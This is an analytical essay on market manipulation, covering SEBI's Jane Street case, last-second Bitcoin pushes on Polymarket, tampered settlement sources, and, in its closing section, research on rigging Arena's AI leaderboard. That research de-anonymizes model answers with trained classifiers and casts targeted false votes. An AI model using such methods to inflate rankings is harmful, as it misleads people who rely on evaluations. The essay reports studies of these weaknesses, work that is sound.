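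Suppose sellers ask 100 rupees for a share and buyers offer 99. One firm buys at 100, somebody else sells at 99, and they do this a thousand times. Under SEBI's method, the firm would be counted as pushing the price up by 1,000 rupees, even though the price has not changed. The measure does show that Jane Street was repeatedly willing to pay the asking price, but not how much lower the share price would have been without the firm.

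Darius Khambata, a lawyer for Jane Street, told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that shares in the index rose while the firm was selling. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports his argument that prices moved regardless of its trades. Some of SEBI's own figures support this. On July 10, when the firm was supposedly forcing the index down, Bank Nifty futures were at about 52,283 when it began selling them and 52,312 when it stopped. They might have risen further without the firm's sales, so this doesn't prove that the sales had no effect. But these figures aren't enough to support SEBI's claim of a sharp decline in the last hour.

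### How investigators prove intent

Older cases about closing prices had more direct evidence. In 2008, the CFTC found that Anthony DiPlacido, a floor trader in New York, had manipulated the settlement prices of electricity futures in 1998. He was trading for an energy company that held much larger options positions tied to those prices. He traded heavily in the last two minutes of the day and sometimes paid more than sellers were asking. Investigators had recordings of his conversations with the company's traders.

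The CFTC also had emails and recorded calls in which staff at Optiver talked about bullying the market. The firm had allegedly agreed to buy at the closing price and then sold oil and gasoline futures around the close. Optiver settled in 2012 for $14 million, many times the roughly $1 million that the CFTC thought it had made. Pirrong (2019) notes in *Derived Pricing* that using the price of one transaction to set the price of another is extremely common in financial markets. Optiver's contract was legal, so without the emails and calls the CFTC would have had to argue from the pattern of trades alone.

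In its interim order against Jane Street, SEBI infers intent from the trading and quotes no comparable messages. It argues that nobody would repeatedly buy and sell shares at a loss within a day unless the trades served another purpose, and it cites an Indian Supreme Court ruling that intentionally trading for a loss is not genuine trading. Over the 18 Bank Nifty days, Jane Street lost about 2 billion rupees on shares and futures and made 44.7 billion on options.

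The losses alone are weak evidence of manipulation, since a hedger also expects to lose money on one side when the other side gains. The repetition is better evidence, because the same reversal on 15 separate days is unlikely to have been an accident. Jane Street also traded about five times as much in the Bank Nifty's shares and futures on January 17 as on the day before.

However, SEBI found those 18 days by starting with the 30 on which the firm had made the most from Bank Nifty options. Jane Street may have traded in the same way on other days and lost. Any such days would be worth examining, since a firm that could reliably move the index in the direction it wanted should have few of them. SEBI says that it doesn't treat profits as evidence of wrongdoing and that the remaining days still need investigation. The gains it calls unlawful on the 18 days are about an eighth of the 365 billion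 rupees that Jane Street made in India between January 2023 and March 2025.

Jane Street also told the tribunal that earlier reviews of its trading by the exchange and SEBI itself had found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026). SEBI says its officials reached the opposite view in February 2025, after a more detailed examination. The regulator has since brought a similar case against two related Indian entities. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes allegations that they used futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid shares and profit on options.

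The order initially barred Jane Street from trading in India. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) explains that the ban would lapse once the firm placed the 48.4 billion rupees in escrow. The firm did so, but by October 2026 it had not resumed trading there.

Jane Street is still seeking complete order logs, including who was on the other side of each trade. SEBI says these identities are irrelevant because it has not accused the firm of colluding with anyone. On October 21, 2026, after arguments on this request, both sides submitted written responses and the tribunal reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI told the tribunal that it was still investigating, so there is no final finding on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

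## What does the five-minute Bitcoin contract show?

In the Jane Street case, investigators could match one firm's share trades to its options, but their order covered only 21 days. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract settles 288 times a day and a public blockchain records every bet, so researchers can compare thousands of settlements. But they can't tell who was trading bitcoin itself at the time. The main study of the contract is *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu.

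### How the contract settles

An Up contract pays a dollar if bitcoin's price after five minutes is at or above its price at the start. Otherwise a Down contract pays the dollar. The contracts launched on February 12, with a trading fee that peaks at 1.56% when the odds are even (Polymarket, 2026).

The contract settles on a price feed from a company called Chainlink. Several firms each calculate an average bitcoin price across many exchanges, weighted by volume. Each operator in Chainlink's network takes the median of these averages, and the feed publishes the median of the operators' answers. Until August 2026, Polymarket compared a single reading of the feed at the start of the five minutes with one at the end.

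Taking the middle value protects the feed against an abnormal price on one exchange. It protects much less against trading that actually moves the price on Binance, the largest bitcoin exchange, because traders who profit from price gaps quickly bring prices on the other exchanges close to Binance's. The feed normally stays within a few hundredths of a percent of Binance's price.

The push can be small, too. In the contract's first two months, half of the five-minute periods ended with bitcoin within 0.066% of its starting price, or $46 when bitcoin is at $70,000. In a typical five minutes, people traded about $3 million of bitcoin on Binance and 105,000 contracts on Polymarket. A manipulator has to outweigh only the part of that $3 million that other people trade in the last few seconds.

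### The last ten seconds

Dai and colleagues measured one-sided trading, the size of the gap between what impatient buyers bought and what impatient sellers sold, whichever was larger. They divided each five-minute period into 30 ten-second intervals and compared the last interval with the first 25. They then compared this difference across two periods: July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any such contract, and the eight weeks from February 12 to April 8, 2026.

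After the contract launched, one-sided trading on Binance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period rose 50% relative to the rest of the period. Price changes in those seconds were 15% larger. A generally busier bitcoin market can't explain this, because it would have raised trading in the rest of the period too, but a new fashion for trading on the five-minute mark could explain it.

Late one-sided trading was larger when the bet was close, which makes habit a less likely explanation. In about 6% of contracts, Up cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds to go. Late one-sided trading in these contracts, again measured relative to earlier trading in the same five minutes, was about 3.9 times as large as in the rest. Somebody who buys bitcoin on the five-minute mark out of habit has no reason to trade more when a Polymarket bet is close.

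Prices also began to bounce back after the launch. Before it, a move in the last ten seconds didn't predict the move in the next ten. Afterward, about a tenth of the move reversed within ten seconds, and about a quarter in even contests. News should move a price permanently, so the reversals suggest trades with no information behind them. The part that didn't reverse may reflect news, or pushes that other traders mistook for news, as in Kumar and Seppi's model.

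### Upsets and profits

To find the contracts with the largest pushes, Dai and colleagues divided one-sided trading in the last ten seconds by its typical level earlier in the same contract. They flagged the top tenth (1,613 of 16,073 contracts), where this ratio was at least 16. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million in the flagged contracts and $68,000 in the others. Weekends, when bitcoin trading is thinner, accounted for 44% of the flagged contracts and 27% of the others.

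Many flagged contracts ended in upsets. When one side cost at least 90 cents with ten seconds left, the underdog won only 1% of the time in unflagged contracts. In flagged contracts where the late trading went against the favorite, the underdog won 34% of the time (about 104 of 304). Someone who paid 5 cents for a 34% chance of winning would get back almost seven times their money on average.

The blockchain shows which wallets made money. Dai and colleagues labeled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged contracts and made at least $2,000 on them in total. They identified market makers by behavior, such as constantly offering to trade and ending each contract with little money at stake on the result, and they labeled everyone else retail.

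| Group | Wallets | Flagged contracts | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manipulators" | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Retail and others | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These profits don't subtract Polymarket's fees or anything the winners spent on moving bitcoin's price, which could be large. The 821 wallets made about $5,100 per flagged contract. If their owners did all the late trading themselves, paying 0.1% to buy $1.7 million of bitcoin and another 0.1% to sell it, the trading would have cost them $3,400 per contract.

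### A more liquid market with a less informative price

Dai and colleagues also built a model in which someone buys an Up contract for 50 cents. One order then arrives in the bitcoin market, followed by another just before settlement. As in Kumar and Seppi's model, the market maker can't tell which orders are informed, so he raises his price after a purchase and lowers it after a sale.

The manipulator knows nothing about bitcoin. If the first order is a purchase, the price is already in her favor and she does nothing. If it is a sale, she buys bitcoin at the last moment to push the price back up.

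The market maker knows that people do this, so he raises the price by less when a late purchase follows an early sale. Everyone who buys bitcoin at that moment pays less, so the market is more liquid. But the price is less informative about what bitcoin is worth, because some of the purchases come from someone who doesn't know its value.

The data support the first half of this. In the last ten seconds of even contests, the amount of bitcoin on offer near the market price on Binance, relative to earlier in the same five minutes, was about 19% higher than in other contracts. On Polymarket, the amount on offer was 64% lower, presumably because anyone who sells a contract to a manipulator is likely to lose.

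The second half depends more on how the model is set up. The manipulator replaces a trader who might have had information, which makes the price less informative even if she never pushes it. The model also assumes that informed traders arrive at a fixed rate. Hanson and Oprea reached the opposite conclusion because in their model the extra noise from manipulators attracts people who do research. A fixed rate seems more realistic for a ten-second window, since nobody can do much research in that time.

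Manipulation makes an ordinary bettor lose money on average even if she never trades with a manipulator. Suppose she buys an Up contract, the first bitcoin order is a sale, and the second is an honest purchase. Without manipulators, the purchase would return the price to where it started, which gives her an even chance of winning. With manipulators around, the market maker suspects the late purchase may be manipulation and raises the price by less, so in the paper's worked example her chance in this situation falls to about 37%. Over all situations, her chance of winning drops from 50% to 47%, but she still pays 50 cents. Her odds fall this much even though, by the model's formulas, manipulators make only about 4% of contract purchases.

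Most of what she loses in the example goes to whoever sells the contracts on Polymarket, and the manipulator keeps very little. But the real market makers lost money in flagged contracts. The sellers' gain also disappears if the model includes two rounds of bitcoin trading before the last one, so it may be a result only of the simplest version.

### Could the late trading be hedging?

A market maker who has sold many Up contracts loses money if bitcoin rises. He can protect himself by buying bitcoin, which might unintentionally push the price above the contract's threshold. Dai and colleagues have two replies to this explanation.

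Late trading overturned many bets that were nearly settled. When a contract costs 99 cents, a small move in bitcoin hardly changes its value, so there is almost nothing to hedge. There is more to hedge at 90 cents. If bitcoin's short-term moves follow a bell curve, a 90-cent contract is about 44% as sensitive to bitcoin's price as a 50-cent contract, compared with 7% for a 99-cent contract. The 34% figure combines contracts at all these prices, so it would be useful to know how many bets were overturned at each price.

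The timing of the bitcoin purchases is also hard to explain as hedging. In flagged contracts where the late push was upward, the market makers steadily sold Up contracts until they were about 1,350 contracts short. Someone hedging this risk as it grew would have bought bitcoin steadily too. But net buying on Binance was close to zero for the first three and a half minutes, and about $1.7 million of it came in the last ten seconds.

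Even if the market makers put off hedging until the end, the hedging explanation fails, mainly because hedging would have been a waste of money. Dai and colleagues argue that 1,350 contracts can lose at most about $1,400, and that nobody would spend $1.7 million to protect that. A hedge that large is more plausible than it sounds, because with ten seconds left in an even contest, a move of about 0.02% decides the bet, and the textbook hedge for 1,350 contracts would be roughly $2.6 million of bitcoin. But if that trade cost even 0.05%, it would cost $1,300, about as much as the market makers could lose by not hedging.

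### How much comes from the selection?

The flagged contracts had unusually one-sided trading just before the end. Such trading moves the price whatever the reason for it. If real news about bitcoin breaks with eight seconds to go, people rush to buy, the price crosses the contract's threshold and the underdog wins. So we should expect more upsets among contracts where late trading went against the favorite, even if nobody was manipulating the price.

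Dai and colleagues make the same point about a later period, August to October 2026, when late pushes had mostly stopped. They flagged contracts by one-sided trading over the whole last minute. Underdogs facing a favorite at 90 cents or more won 8.8% of these contracts when the trading went their way, compared with 1.8% of the others. They warn that this gap alone isn't evidence of manipulation, because large trades often come with news. The same caution applies to the 34%, though 34 times the normal rate is a much bigger gap than five times.

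Choosing wallets by profit is a more serious problem. It guarantees that the chosen group shows a gain, and since every dollar won on Polymarket is a dollar someone else lost, everyone else in the table must show a combined loss. The $7.6 million loss for retail traders appears only when the 821 winning wallets are counted separately. With those wallets included, all the traders who weren't market makers gained a combined $0.6 million in flagged contracts.

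According to the paper, the 821 wallets earned almost nothing in the other contracts. This makes it unlikely that their owners were simply better at predicting bitcoin, but it doesn't rule out luck, because people chosen for being lucky on some bets should be about average on the rest.

Dai and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of minimum profit and minimum number of contracts. The selected wallets' profits ranged from $4.1 million to $10 million. But all 20 combinations select wallets by profit, so the test only shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact cutoffs.

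The data also don't directly link trades on Binance to wallets on Polymarket, because the blockchain identifies the wallets but the Binance data don't identify the traders. According to Allium (2026), a data company, its head of research, Elton Shehdula, told Bloomberg the pattern looked real to him. He thought the harder question was whether the people pushing the price on Binance were connected to the wallets collecting the winnings. Some of the 821 may just have learned to spot a push and bet on it. Binance's account records could show whether they were connected to the people pushing the price.

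### The fifteen-minute contract

Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute version since October 2025, with the same price feed and rule. People may program computers to trade on the quarter hour even without such a contract, so Dai and colleagues compared quarter-hour marks with the other five-minute marks before and after the fifteen-minute contract began. They estimate that it increased one-sided trading in the last ten seconds by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. They found no sign that prices bounced back afterwards.

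A longer contract gives bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so fewer contracts end with the price close enough to the start for a manipulator's push to change the outcome. In the model, a push is profitable only when earlier purchases and sales have almost canceled out, which happens less often as the number of orders grows. If the contract is long enough, the manipulator's expected profit falls to zero.

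But the measured difference is larger than the model implies. With the worked example's numbers, going from one round of bitcoin trading to three lowers the chance that a push can decide the bet from 50% to 34%, and the manipulator's expected profit falls by about a third. The measured increase in late trading was smaller by about six sevenths.

The dates may explain part of this. The fifteen-minute figures come from the four months before the five-minute contract opened. The fifteen-minute contract was then the most heavily traded of its kind, but these bets may have attracted less money overall, and fewer people may have worked out how to exploit them. A longer contract probably helps, but this comparison may exaggerate how much. Kalshi's fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver, which opened in August 2026, could provide another test.

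### After Polymarket began to average

Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026) records that on August 7, the site stopped settling these contracts on single readings. For the five-minute contract, both the starting and the final price became 30-second averages, and a week later 60-second averages. A push that lasts ten seconds now moves the average by a sixth of the push's size. To close the same gap, the push has to be six times as large, which by the earlier formula costs 36 times as much.

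Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the first change with the 79 days from August 14. Late one-sided trading on Binance fell from 30% above its pre-launch level to 13% above. In the first period, it was 3.3 times as large in even contests as in other contracts. In the second, that difference disappeared, and prices in even contests no longer tended to bounce back.

This is the paper's best evidence, because it doesn't involve choosing winners. When Polymarket changed its rule, manipulators had a reason to stop trading late, but people reacting to news about bitcoin did not. Hedgers also had a reason to stop, because under the new rule most of the average is already fixed by the last ten seconds and the contract hardly responds to bitcoin's price. The change therefore makes news an unlikely explanation for most of the late trading, but we still need the argument about cost to rule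 out hedging.

Upsets became rare as well. Before the switch, underdogs facing a favorite priced at 90 cents or more won 27% of flagged contracts when late trading moved in their favor. Afterwards they won 2.5%, compared with 2% in unflagged contracts. The drop would have happened whatever the traders' motive, because the last ten seconds now have so little weight.

By the same rule as before, 921 wallets qualified as manipulators in the 79 days before the switch, and they made $7.4 million in profits on flagged contracts. Only 323 of them kept trading afterwards, and they made a total of $8,000 on flagged contracts. Their average profit per flagged contract fell from $3,168 to $6.

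Some or all of that fall could be regression to the mean. The hundred people who won the most at roulette last month will probably do no better than anyone else this month, whether or not the casino has changed its wheels. If the 921 wallets had only been lucky, we would expect them to make roughly nothing in the next period, which is close to what happened. A better test would pick the winners from February to April and check whether they kept winning from May to early August, when the contract still settled on single readings.

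Other things changed around the same time. Bloomberg reported on the suspected manipulation in July, which may have deterred some people. Polymarket cut a built-in delay on some crypto orders from 250 to 50 milliseconds on August 17, then raised it to 150 in September. These changes may have affected who could profit on Polymarket, but there is no obvious reason they would make people stop buying bitcoin on Binance at the end of close contests.

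Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their pushes over the whole minute. Dai and colleagues found that a little of the one-sided trading had moved earlier, but it was no greater in even contests than in others. When they flagged contracts by trading over the full minute and applied the same profit rule, they identified 184 wallets with $1.1 million in profits on flagged contracts. These wallets made another $3.5 million on unflagged contracts and won about equally often on both, so they had no advantage when there was a large push.

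The $1.1 million also roughly indicates how much profit the rule identifies when there is probably little manipulation. People were betting less by then. At the earlier volume, the figure would have been about $1.8 million, or a quarter of the $7.4 million. Luck could account for more than a quarter of the $7.4 million, because when last-second upsets are frequent, some people win more by chance.

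## What happens when bets settle on a report, a sensor or a public count?

Polymarket could protect its bitcoin contract by averaging because bitcoin's price is available every second. Many other contracts settle on something that a single organization publishes, such as a news report, a temperature or a music chart. The publisher usually earns nothing from the betting and may not know about it. Someone with a large bet can put pressure on the author of a report, tamper with an instrument, inflate a count with fake activity or, if the bet is about her own actions, do what she bet on.

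### A reporter and a $14 million bet

On March 10, 2026, during the war with Iran, an Iranian missile exploded in a forest about 500 meters from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported on the paper's live blog that it had hit an open area and injured nobody. He describes the aftermath of his report in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026).

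People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under Polymarket's rules, an intercepted missile didn't count, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage. Everyone who had bet No therefore needed the explosion to have come from an intercepted missile's debris. Few people could check this themselves, and Fabian's report was evidence against it.

"Aviv" sent the first email the same day, saying that local authorities had corrected their reports and asking Fabian to update his. Fabian replied that, based on what he knew from the military, a warhead had hit the ground, and that the video showed an explosion much too large for a fragment. The next day, "Daniel" began asking for the same change. Somebody then forged a reply in which Fabian agreed that the missile had been intercepted and promised a correction, and a screenshot of it circulated on X. If whoever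 settled the contract had believed the forgery, the bettors wouldn't have needed Fabian's cooperation.

A journalist at another outlet also asked Fabian to change the report, on behalf of an acquaintance. When the journalist learned why the change mattered, he confronted the acquaintance, who admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered him part of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian.

Shortly after midnight on March 15, "Haim" began threatening Fabian on WhatsApp and gave him half an hour to change the report. He wrote that Fabian was about to cost his group $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. He added that Fabian could still end the matter and come away with money. Later messages mentioned Fabian's neighborhood, parents and siblings. A caller who sounded like a young man posed as a female lawyer looking into Fabian's supposed market manipulation. That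 afternoon, Haim wrote: "86 minutes left. You are the only one responsible for your life."

Fabian did not change the report, although The Inquirer (2026) reported that the threats frightened him enough to consider it. He gave evidence to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats but did not answer questions about whether the police had contacted it or whether it could help identify the suspects. Later that day, it announced that it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would pass their details to the authorities. The bans suggest that at least some of the senders were Polymarket users. Haim is the only source for the $900,000 figure.

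These bettors offered a bribe out of their winnings, so they would have paid only if they won, whereas a trader who buys bitcoin to move its price bears the cost even if the attempt fails. For someone holding contracts that would pay $900,000, a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning is worth $90,000. The main risk in trying is punishment. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept such an offer.

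### An edit to a war map

Polymarket often settles bets on the war in Ukraine with maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. In November 2025, people had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map on November 15 to show a Russian advance, the contract paid out, and the advance was then removed. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported profits of up to 33,000% on some of the bets. At that rate, a buyer paid about 0.3 cents for each dollar won.

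In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute confirmed an unauthorized edit and apologized for it, but did not mention betting. The timing of the edit is unclear. The institute dated it to the night of November 15 to 16, Eastern time, while 404 Media put the false advance nearly a day earlier, just before 10:48 UTC on November 15 (5:48 a.m. in Washington).

On November 18, the institute removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, but the institute did not confirm this. The edit and its removal fit the bet suspiciously well, but no public evidence shows that whoever made the edit held a contract or took money from someone who did.

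The institute told 404 Media that it objected to the use of its maps for betting and had not consented to it. It now labels the map provisional while staff are changing it and final when they finish. Settling contracts only on the final version would have prevented an edit that lasted one night from affecting them, but it would give bettors a reason to corrupt the final version instead.

### A thermometer at an airport

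On the evening of April 15, 2026, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a rise from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, passing the day's earlier high of 18.8°C. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes this spike and a similar one on April 6. Polymarket used the station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. The contracts for those two days attracted about $1.4 million, and each drew more than twice the usual amount. One trader made over $21,000 by betting that the high on April 15 would not be 18°C.

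Météo-France, the French forecasting agency, filed a police complaint for tampering. It told DL News that it relied on "physical findings" on one of its instruments as well as the data, which is stronger evidence than strange readings alone. When Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) appeared later that month, police were still investigating and nobody had publicly established how the sensor warmed up, though one guess was that someone had used a hair dryer.

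The daily high is easy to manipulate because one false reading can set it. If a sensor reads five degrees too high for 12 minutes, the average over 24 hours rises by only 0.04 degrees, but the maximum can rise by five. On April 19, Polymarket switched to readings from Le Bourget, another Paris airport.

Pilots and air traffic controllers also use these readings. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the spikes to Météo-France, warned that errors could be dangerous because the data help determine takeoffs and the choice of runway. If the tampering happened, it put people at risk who had nothing to do with the bet.

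### Half a million fake streams

On June 29, 2026, streams of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" rose by nearly 70%, moving it from fourth place to first on Spotify's daily US chart, where it had been near the top for weeks. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket after a song's chart run* (2026) reports that Spotify traced a large share of the disputed streams to bots and removed about 500,000 streams. By then, Kalshi had paid out on a contract with about $3 million in trading, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on prediction market* (2026).

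Both articles describe the contract as a bet on the most-streamed song of June, but Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* gives the contract's title as "Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?" One day of fake streams can easily put a song at the top of a daily chart, but it would rarely change which song had the most streams over a month, so the title's wording better explains a push on June 29. A bet worded that way has the same weakness as a bet on the daily high temperature, because one false result is enough to change the outcome.

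A week earlier, traders had put the song's chances at about 2.5%. The Next Web estimated that a winner could make around 20 times the stake, which implies a price closer to 5 cents. At 5 cents, $2,000 buys 40,000 contracts, and a win brings a profit of $38,000, or 7.6 cents for each of 500,000 fake streams. If the fake streams were certain to win the bet, buying them would be profitable at any price below 7.6 cents each.

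The fake streams also only need to last until the contract settles. Castle, which sells software for detecting fake accounts, points out that an operator can keep a stock of accounts and reuse them for many bets. Castle found Polymarket contracts on viewing hours on the video site Twitch and on Arena's ranking of AI models. Garbage Day adds that Kalshi and Polymarket have both offered bets on "mindshare", an AI-generated rating of online popularity that was so easy to manipulate that its makers had already changed the ranking system twice.

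Caleb Davies, a Kalshi trader who reported the jump in streams, calculated the odds of it happening by chance as one in 77 octillion. His calculation assumes that daily changes follow a bell curve, but viral videos can make large jumps far more common than a bell curve predicts. Spotify confirmed to WIRED that it had found artificial streaming, according to Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams*. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show who paid for the bots. Garbage Day notes that nobody has hard evidence against Kalshi traders, and nothing suggests that Todd was involved.

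Another trader, writing in InGame, describes reporting suspected fake streams of two other songs and asking Kalshi to delay payment until someone had investigated. The trader was not neutral, but the request was reasonable because a short delay does little harm to honest winners.

### When the subject settles the bet

In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words would be said on the call. There is no evidence that Armstrong had placed a bet himself, but he could settle other people's bets in a few seconds and at no cost.

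*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) summarizes the CFTC's order against the former US congressman George Santos. He traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, while posting misleading messages about whether he would go, to move the price in his favor. The order required him to give up about $17,570 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years. *'I bet on myself. Literally'* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that Kalshi banned him for life.

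The misleading posts made this manipulation, although the headline on Neumeister's article called it insider trading. That term would fit a trader who only exploited knowledge of his own plans. The fine was small. When the penalty is about equal to the profit, cheating pays on average if the chance of getting caught is below one half, unless the trader also cares about the ban or his reputation.

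Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) quotes a Kalshi rule that bars anyone with influence over an event from trading on it. Kalshi had already used the rule to fine two political candidates who traded on their own candidacies. But a trading ban can't stop someone like Armstrong from deciding the outcome of a bet he has no money in.

### Should exchanges refuse these contracts?

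Macey and Enriques call a contract "corruption-prone" if people in the market can materially influence the event it settles on, directly or through others, whether or not anyone intends to. They argue that exchanges should usually refuse to list such contracts.

Their model is a rule from insurance law. Someone who insures a stranger's life has a reason to want the stranger dead. Britain's Life Assurance Act 1774 made such policies void unless the buyer had an "insurable interest", meaning she would suffer a real loss from the death, and it limited the payout to the value of that interest. The law removed the reason to commit the murder instead of "prosecuting murder more vigorously", as Macey and Enriques put it in a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2026).

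Macey and Enriques favor the same approach for bets because rigging can be very hard to detect. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. Pitchers often miss the strike zone, so a deliberate miss looks like any other. Macey and Enriques also think that refusing these contracts would do society little harm, because hardly anyone needs a forecast of the next pitch. Banning shares to prevent insider trading, by contrast, would stop companies from raising money.

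They contrast their proposal with one by Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh, who would treat rigging an outcome as an automatic violation and punish it aggressively. That would preserve whatever information the contracts provide, but somebody would have to find the culprits. In the "Earrings" case, Spotify found that the streams were fake, but that did not identify who had paid for them.

### Which useful contracts would disappear?

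Macey and Enriques's examples of problematic contracts include bets on whether a flight is late, a website goes down or a power grid fails. Some people could use these as insurance. A traveler who will lose a $400 booking if her flight is late could buy 400 contracts that each pay a dollar. She has the kind of interest that the 1774 act requires, but an exchange can't easily tell her from a stranger who plans to delay the flight. An insurer can ask to see her ticket and limit the payout to her loss. If insurers offer this cover at a reasonable price, she loses little when the exchange refuses the contract.

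Contracts on resignations are harder to replace. Whether a prime minister will resign this month is one person's decision, but voters, companies and other governments may all want a forecast. Macey and Enriques think that refusing contracts on a candidate's own withdrawal loses little forecasting value. This is hard to accept for a presidential nominee, who is also unlikely to give up a chance at the presidency to win a bet. Macey and Enriques's definition is based on whether someone can influence the event, but the danger also depends on how the possible winnings compare with what the decision is already worth to that person.

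They would make exceptions for contracts that an exchange could justify by verifying the result independently, limiting the size of bets or barring the people involved from trading. They would also allow bets on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, which 12 people make, because businesses need to hedge against changes in rates. But they say elsewhere that businesses mostly hedge with conventional derivatives, so the information in the price seems a better reason to keep these contracts. That reason would also apply to bets on many resignations.

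The insurance analogy also fits only loosely. A strict rule of insurable interest would ban most bets on elections, because most bettors have no particular loss to insure against. Macey and Enriques don't want such a ban, since those bettors help produce the forecast. They borrow the idea of refusing dangerous contracts in advance, but use a different test for danger.

That test fits Armstrong and Santos well, but it is harder to apply to Fabian and the Paris thermometer, because no ordinary bettor controls Iran's missiles or the weather. Macey and Enriques would also exclude contracts with "compromised settlement sources". If that means any source a determined bettor could threaten or tamper with, it would rule out most contracts that depend on one reporter or one instrument, including useful weather contracts. If it means only sources already known to be corrupt, it would have allowed the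 Paris contracts. Macey and Enriques might still reject the bet on Iran, because they would exclude bets on events that cause grave harm and have little forecasting value.

Hallali noticed the spikes in Paris because his company certifies insurance for clients at the airport. These policies pay automatically when specified conditions are met, without proof of a loss. A client who would lose money in a heat wave has an insurable interest, and she has little reason to want a heat wave because the payout only makes up for her loss. But if the sensor falsely reports one, she gets the payout without the loss, so her insurable interest doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with the thermometer.

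## How easily can an AI leaderboard be moved?

Like Spotify's chart, Arena's ranking of AI models is based on what members of the public do online, and people bet on it. Visitors to the site vote between answers from two anonymous models and see the models' names only after voting. Arena doesn't count votes on models that visitors chose themselves, but it invites visitors to vote as often as they like. According to Arena (2026), more than 10 million people use the site each month, and users have cast over 82 million votes.

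The Bradley–Terry method turns these votes into scores. Someone who wants a model to rank higher can cast false votes. The model's developer may not need to, because it can test many versions and publish only the best result.

### How many votes separate the leaders

CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, which reproduces Arena's table from spring 2026, puts two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, with 1502 and 1501 points. Each has 12,000 to 13,000 votes and a margin of error of six points.

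Suppose a model has won 6,000 of 12,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. If it gets 35 more votes and wins them all, its share rises from 50% to 50.15%, which adds one point to its score. So about 35 votes could have changed the leader. A list Arena published in September 2026 has a Claude model at 1506 and a Meta model at 1500. By the same arithmetic, closing that six-point gap would take about 210 votes.

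The scores are close further down as well. When Hays, Li and colleagues checked the ranking for *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), the first model was winning only 58% of its votes against the twentieth, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or three per place.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched 57,477 past Arena votes for the ones that most affected the ranking. Reversing three votes or deleting five changed the leader. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports a similar result from researchers at MIT and IBM, who needed to remove only 0.003% of the votes to change the leader.

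An outsider can't delete or reverse other people's votes but can add new ones, and adding nine well-chosen votes also changed the leader. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested how many changes would put one model above another by more than the margin of error. Across their datasets, this took 13 times as many on average. This suggests that the leader was easy to change mostly because the top two models were practically tied, which matters mainly to people who bet on first place.

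### False votes in simulation

In 2025, two groups of researchers estimated how many false votes an outsider would need to move Arena's ranking. Both added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real past votes, so neither affected the live ranking.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a voter could tell which model wrote an answer. Most models will give their name when asked, but Arena throws out votes when an answer reveals it. The researchers therefore trained simple programs to recognize a model by the words it uses. In tests on 22 models, with well-chosen questions, these programs could distinguish a target model's answers from those of other models more than 95% of the time.

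They then simulated an attacker who votes only when she thinks she has recognized her target. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. Moving the model in 129th place up four places took only 381 votes, because it had far fewer honest votes to outweigh.

But the attacker can't choose which models she sees. With 129 models, her target appears in about one contest in 65, so she has to ask 45,000 questions to cast those 696 votes. Because the target appears so rarely, her mistaken votes can outnumber her correct ones even at 95% accuracy. If she wrongly thinks she sees it in 5% of the other contests, she will cast about 2,200 mistaken votes. These should mostly cancel out because they are spread across many models, but they give Arena more strange votes to notice.

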